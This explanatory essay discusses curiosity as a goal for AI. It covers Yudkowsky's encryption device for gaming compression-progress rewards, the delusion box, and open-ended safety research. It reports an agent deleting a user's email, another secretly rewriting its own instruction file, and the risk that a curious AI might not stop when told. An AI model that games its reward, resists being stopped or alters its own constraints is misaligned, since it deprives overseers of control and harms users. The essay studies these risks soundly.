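Alexander's main objection to the first premise is that training rewards behavior, and many different aims can produce the same behavior. An AI that uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons would pass any test of curiosity. But its aim might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, leaving nothing to be uncertain about. An AI curious only about things that already exist might stop people from having children, because the children's behavior would complicate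 its predictions.

These cases are invented, and Alexander calls one of his own examples exaggerated. They still raise a real difficulty, because agents trained on the different reward definitions in this report behave alike in many settings but very differently in front of a noisy television.

Musk's plan also has a more ordinary problem: a developer's instructions can fail to produce the intended behavior. In 2025, when xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations, according to *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please. The episode doesn't show what a machine that did care about truth would do. On that question, Yudkowsky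 and Soares argue that free and healthy people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began to harm people, but an AI with curiosity as its final goal might not stop. He adds that obedient AIs are useful for office work, so developers get practice controlling weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Obedience also has risks, since it leaves the owner's intentions as the main safeguard. Alexander hopes that with many owners and many AIs, no single goal would decide the future.

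### Discoveries made to order

Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to have a "superstimulus", something that scores extremely well but people would find boring. Yudkowsky had already described one for compression progress, which Schmidhuber proposed as a goal for AI at the Singularity Summit in 2009, giving science and art as examples of what it would encourage. In the question period, Yudkowsky replied that the agent could score higher by building a device that encrypts simple data and then reveals the key.

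Here is one version of the device:

1. It picks a random key of 256 bits.
2. It uses a cipher and the key to turn a million zeros into a million bits that look random, and displays them.
3. The agent's compressor finds no pattern, so it needs a million bits to store them.
4. The device displays the key.
5. The compressor replaces the million bits with an instruction to regenerate them from the key.

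If the program for the cipher takes 2,000 bits and each instruction to run it takes 50, the first round saves 997,950 bits. (The key takes 256 bits before and after.) Each later round saves 999,950 bits because the compressor already has the program.

A genuine discovery brings much less reward over time than the device does. Once the agent has found the program for the digits of π, it can already compress new digits, so they bring no further reward. The device's next key makes the next million bits unpredictable again. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits a second. At that rate, each round would take about ten seconds, and almost every bit the agent received would turn into reward.

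#### Would a full history help?

Testing compressors on the whole history detects forgetting, but it doesn't detect the device, because every block is new and its compressed size really does fall.

Whether the later rounds earn a reward depends on how the compressor works. If it predicts the history in order, it reaches each block before that block's key, so it can predict the block only after storing the key in its own program. Each round therefore improves the compressor and earns the full reward.

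A compressor that can look ahead needs only one general rule, to check whether a key follows the block. After the first round, the old compressor has this rule too. Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new compressors on the same history, including the new key, so both compress it equally well and the reward is 0. A more elaborate device could still produce reward by changing the cipher every time and giving hints, so that the compressor had to work out a new program in each round.

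#### Would foresight help?

Because the controller maximizes expected progress, one with better foresight would choose the device sooner. A more powerful compressor would help if it could break the cipher, but the cipher has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys.

An ideal Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power could consider every possible key. If it knew the cipher, it could usually identify the key from a few hundred bits of each block and predict the rest. Its information gain would be at most 256 bits per round, about a 4,000th of the limited compressor's reward. Most of the reward from this exploit therefore comes from the agent's computational limits. But the ideal learner would still collect 256 bits per round if it counted each new key as a fact worth knowing.

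A designer could instead reward only progress the agent didn't expect. This would make the device worthless to an agent that understood it, but would also remove the reward for opening a textbook the agent expected to learn from.

A defender could call the device a form of entertainment, since people make puzzles and mystery novels that work in a similar way, but people get tired of puzzles and want other things as well. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Rayhawk with the related point that something can be interesting by Schmidhuber's definition without being interesting to people.

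Yudkowsky argues more generally in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that people who propose a single value as sufficient for an AI tend to think only of the good ways to satisfy it. Science and art do produce compression progress, but a machine that maximizes it has no reason to stop at the examples its designer had in mind.

### Knowledge-seeking agents and the delusion box

In 2011, Laurent Orseau introduced knowledge-seeking agents, which are ideal learners with unlimited computing power. They receive no external reward and value only what rules out hypotheses about the world. The first version assumed a world without randomness, where each hypothesis predicts exactly one result for every action.

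If four such hypotheses are equally likely, an experiment with a different result for each always gives 2 bits of information. An experiment that separates one hypothesis from the other three gives 2 bits a quarter of the time and 0.42 bits otherwise, for an average of 0.81, so the agent chooses the first experiment. In a random world, the original measure would bring back the noisy-TV problem. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter therefore replaced it with information gain, and proved that the new agent does not treat noise as information.

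Mark Ring and Orseau used the delusion box in 2011 to test several kinds of ideal agent. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to show any observations. An agent that maximizes a reward signal programs the box to show the highest reward. A goal-seeking agent makes its observations show the goal as reached, and one that aims to predict correctly makes its observations predictable, which has the same effect as staying in a dark room.

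The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting reason to use the box. It knows the program it put there, so it can't learn anything from the output that it couldn't have worked out, and the box hides the world it wants to learn about. This is an advantage of curiosity over ordinary reward, since the agent has to keep observing the world to get what it values.

A real machine is less protected, because it can't work out everything its own programs imply. It could put Yudkowsky's device inside the box and be rewarded for apparent discoveries about its own output. The result also covers only self-deception, so an agent that refuses the box and studies the real world may still harm the people in it.

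### When the aims are open-ended

Curiosity is one way to build an open-ended system, which keeps producing new behaviors or artifacts with no fixed end point. Biological evolution is the usual model. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels at which the aims of such a system can diverge. The table applies them to an imaginary robot and to evolution, treated as if it had a designer who wanted beneficial intelligence.

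| Level | Evolution | A curious household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective: what the designer wants | Beneficial intelligence | Skills that help the family |
| Explicit incentive: what the system rewards | Survival and reproduction | Learning progress |
| Agent incentives: what the resulting agents pursue | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives | Perhaps opening unfamiliar containers |

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is close to the designer's goal. A designer who wants an accurate classifier, for instance, rewards accuracy. In an open-ended system, the incentive is more like a guess about what will eventually lead to the goal, so the designer has less control. The agents' own incentives can then diverge from the one the designer set. Hunger, for example, once kept people alive, but in rich countries obesity now kills more people than starvation does.

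Ecoffet and colleagues don't think such divergence is always bad. People use contraception and value art and justice for their own sake, and much of what they think worthwhile would disappear if they cared only about reproducing. An open-ended system might likewise produce agents that go beyond their incentives in good ways. But a designer who wanted to control those agents would face a problem, since evolution's incentive to reproduce no longer controls what people do. The human case is also weak evidence that an AI's values would turn out well, because people are judging their own values by their own standards.

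Ecoffet and colleagues ask how repeatable open-ended processes are, because a designer could plan for outcomes that recur. Natural experiments, such as the long isolation of Australian animals, have not settled how repeatable evolution is. They also compare two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better weapons. In the other, a central agency controls all research, which prevents some harm but slows progress. Ecoffet and colleagues don't say where the right balance lies, and they offer a research program more than a set of safeguards.

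#### New, but still learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict what a system will make next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system has to satisfy two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, some T′ after T has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
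- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Someone who has seen 10 aircraft designs might have an average error of 0.4 in predicting the 20th and 0.6 in predicting the 30th. After they have seen 15 designs, those errors might fall to 0.3 and 0.5. Later designs are harder to predict, but seeing more designs reduces the error.

The definition excludes both kinds of noisy television. Static stops being novel once the observer has learned its statistics. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays novel, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

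Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence will need to be open-ended. Their definition of open-endedness also bears on whether humanity would stay interesting to a machine. In one of their illustrations, a mouse can't learn from aircraft designs, a human engineering student can, and a superintelligent alien understands them but finds nothing new. A superintelligent machine might likewise find nothing new in human culture.

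For safety, they treat humans as the most important observers. If a system's products became too complex for people to learn from, it would no longer be open-ended for them, though it might still be for an AI with a better memory. They therefore want systems that explain their products or teach their users, and that alert people to unexpected and important results. They also suggest reinforcement learning methods that limit dangerous exploration and large side effects. Steering such a system without ending its open-endedness remains an unsolved problem.

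Learnability is a weak guarantee of human control, because it only requires that predictions improve. A person could learn to predict that each new virus from a design system will be more infectious than the last and still have no way to stop it.

#### When a safety test expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt nearly the same definition in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* and examine its consequences for safety testing. They define the risk of a future artifact as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer has seen so far. An artifact passes if this risk is at most ε. A certificate of safety fails when one artifact passes but a later one exceeds the limit. Because the system never stops making new artifacts, a single test before release can't cover them all.

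The examples come from OpenClaw, a recent AI agent that is not fully open-ended. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's email after it compressed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behavior, and its user noticed only two weeks later. These cases show that long-running agents can lose or change their constraints. They are weaker evidence about open-endedness, because the first agent failed by losing an instruction rather than by exploring.

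Sheth and colleagues also argue that a designer can't maximize speed, novelty and safety together, and that improving any two must worsen the third. They give examples but no proof. Some cases seem to contradict the claim, since a better monitor could make a system safer without making it slower or less inventive. Novelty alone also doesn't imply danger, since a program that writes ever stranger poems becomes less predictable to a fixed observer but not necessarily more harmful.

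They propose four kinds of safeguard:

- **Oversight during operation.** Cheap monitors check everything and pass suspicious cases to better monitors or to people. The monitors would also have to learn as the system changes.
- **Constraints on exploration.** The system could stay close to behavior known to be safe, obey fixed rules, or work within a budget for how complex its products may become.
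- **Repeated alignment.** Developers would update the system's goals and its training on human preferences as it acquires new abilities.
- **Continuous testing.** Tests would get harder as the system improved, and adversarial testers would examine the whole process as well as its current version.

The rule about staying close to safe behavior shows how hard it is to combine safety with novelty. If a new behavior must lie within a distance ε of a fixed safe set, the system eventually runs out of new things to try. If each behavior that passes a test joins the safe set, the system can keep going. But after 100 steps it may be as far as 100ε from anything the designers originally approved, so safety depends entirely on the tests.

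Sheth and colleagues agree that open-ended methods can also improve safety, for example by generating varied attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, but they argue that the same inventiveness can produce failures that are harder to foresee. They would accept more freedom in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery. This distinction is sensible for curious agents too, because a mistake in *Mario* only restarts the level.

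### Information as a means

An agent doesn't need a curiosity reward to seek information. *maximal curiousity is not useful* contrasts people who want the truth because it helps them reach their goals with a child who loves dinosaurs and so learns about them.

Suppose a robot has to fetch medicine from one of two cabinets. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing the right one and loses 0.1 if it reads the labels. Its expected reward is 0.5 if it guesses and 0.9 if it reads first, so it reads the labels even without a curiosity reward. After that, more information would not increase its reward.

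Now suppose a nearby drawer holds a patient's records, which contain 10,000 bits that are new to the robot. A curiosity reward of only 0.0001 per bit would make reading them worth as much as fetching the medicine.

Seeking information as a means to another goal can also be harmful. If the records might reveal which cabinet to open, the robot without a curiosity reward would have a reason to read them too. That reason disappears once it has found the medicine, but a robot with an endless task, such as curing every disease, might always have a reason to seek more information.

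Schmidhuber's case for building in curiosity depends on this distinction. In the 2008 paper, he grants that an ideal general problem solver would discover the value of curiosity without a special reward, to the extent that curiosity helped with its tasks. He recommends building it in because real agents have limited computing power and may rarely receive external reward. By this reasoning, the better an agent is at planning, the less it needs a separate reward for learning, so the case is weakest for the very capable machines in Musk's plan.

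### Curiosity as a measured risk

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues list curiosity among "misaligned motives" and define it as the drive to explore or seek information beyond the assigned task or authorized scope. They used two tasks to measure it in 13 advanced language models, and also ran three of those models with extended reasoning switched off.

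The first task gives a model 200 ambiguous requests and measures how often it asks for clarification. The second gives it 150 multiple-choice questions in which exploring something unknown would reduce safety, and measures how often it chooses to explore. The curiosity score is the average of the two rates, from 0 to 1, and higher scores count as riskier.

Models generally scored lower on curiosity than on favoring AI over people or on sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). Many scored around 0.5 or more on those two motives. The researchers later retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to correct every motive that scored above 0.3, and curiosity was not among them.

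The first task doesn't fit the definition well. A model that asks what an ambiguous request means is seeking information to do its assigned task, and is usually acting more safely than one that guesses. A model that asks for clarification 80% of the time and never chooses costly exploration scores 0.40. A model that does each 20% of the time scores only 0.20, although it takes risks to satisfy its curiosity and the first model doesn't.

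The second task is closer to the danger Alexander describes, but it measures a model's stated choices, which may differ from what the model does when it can act. Neither task shows whether the model seeks information for its own sake. A test for that could offer information that is useless for the task and check whether the model still gives something up to get it.
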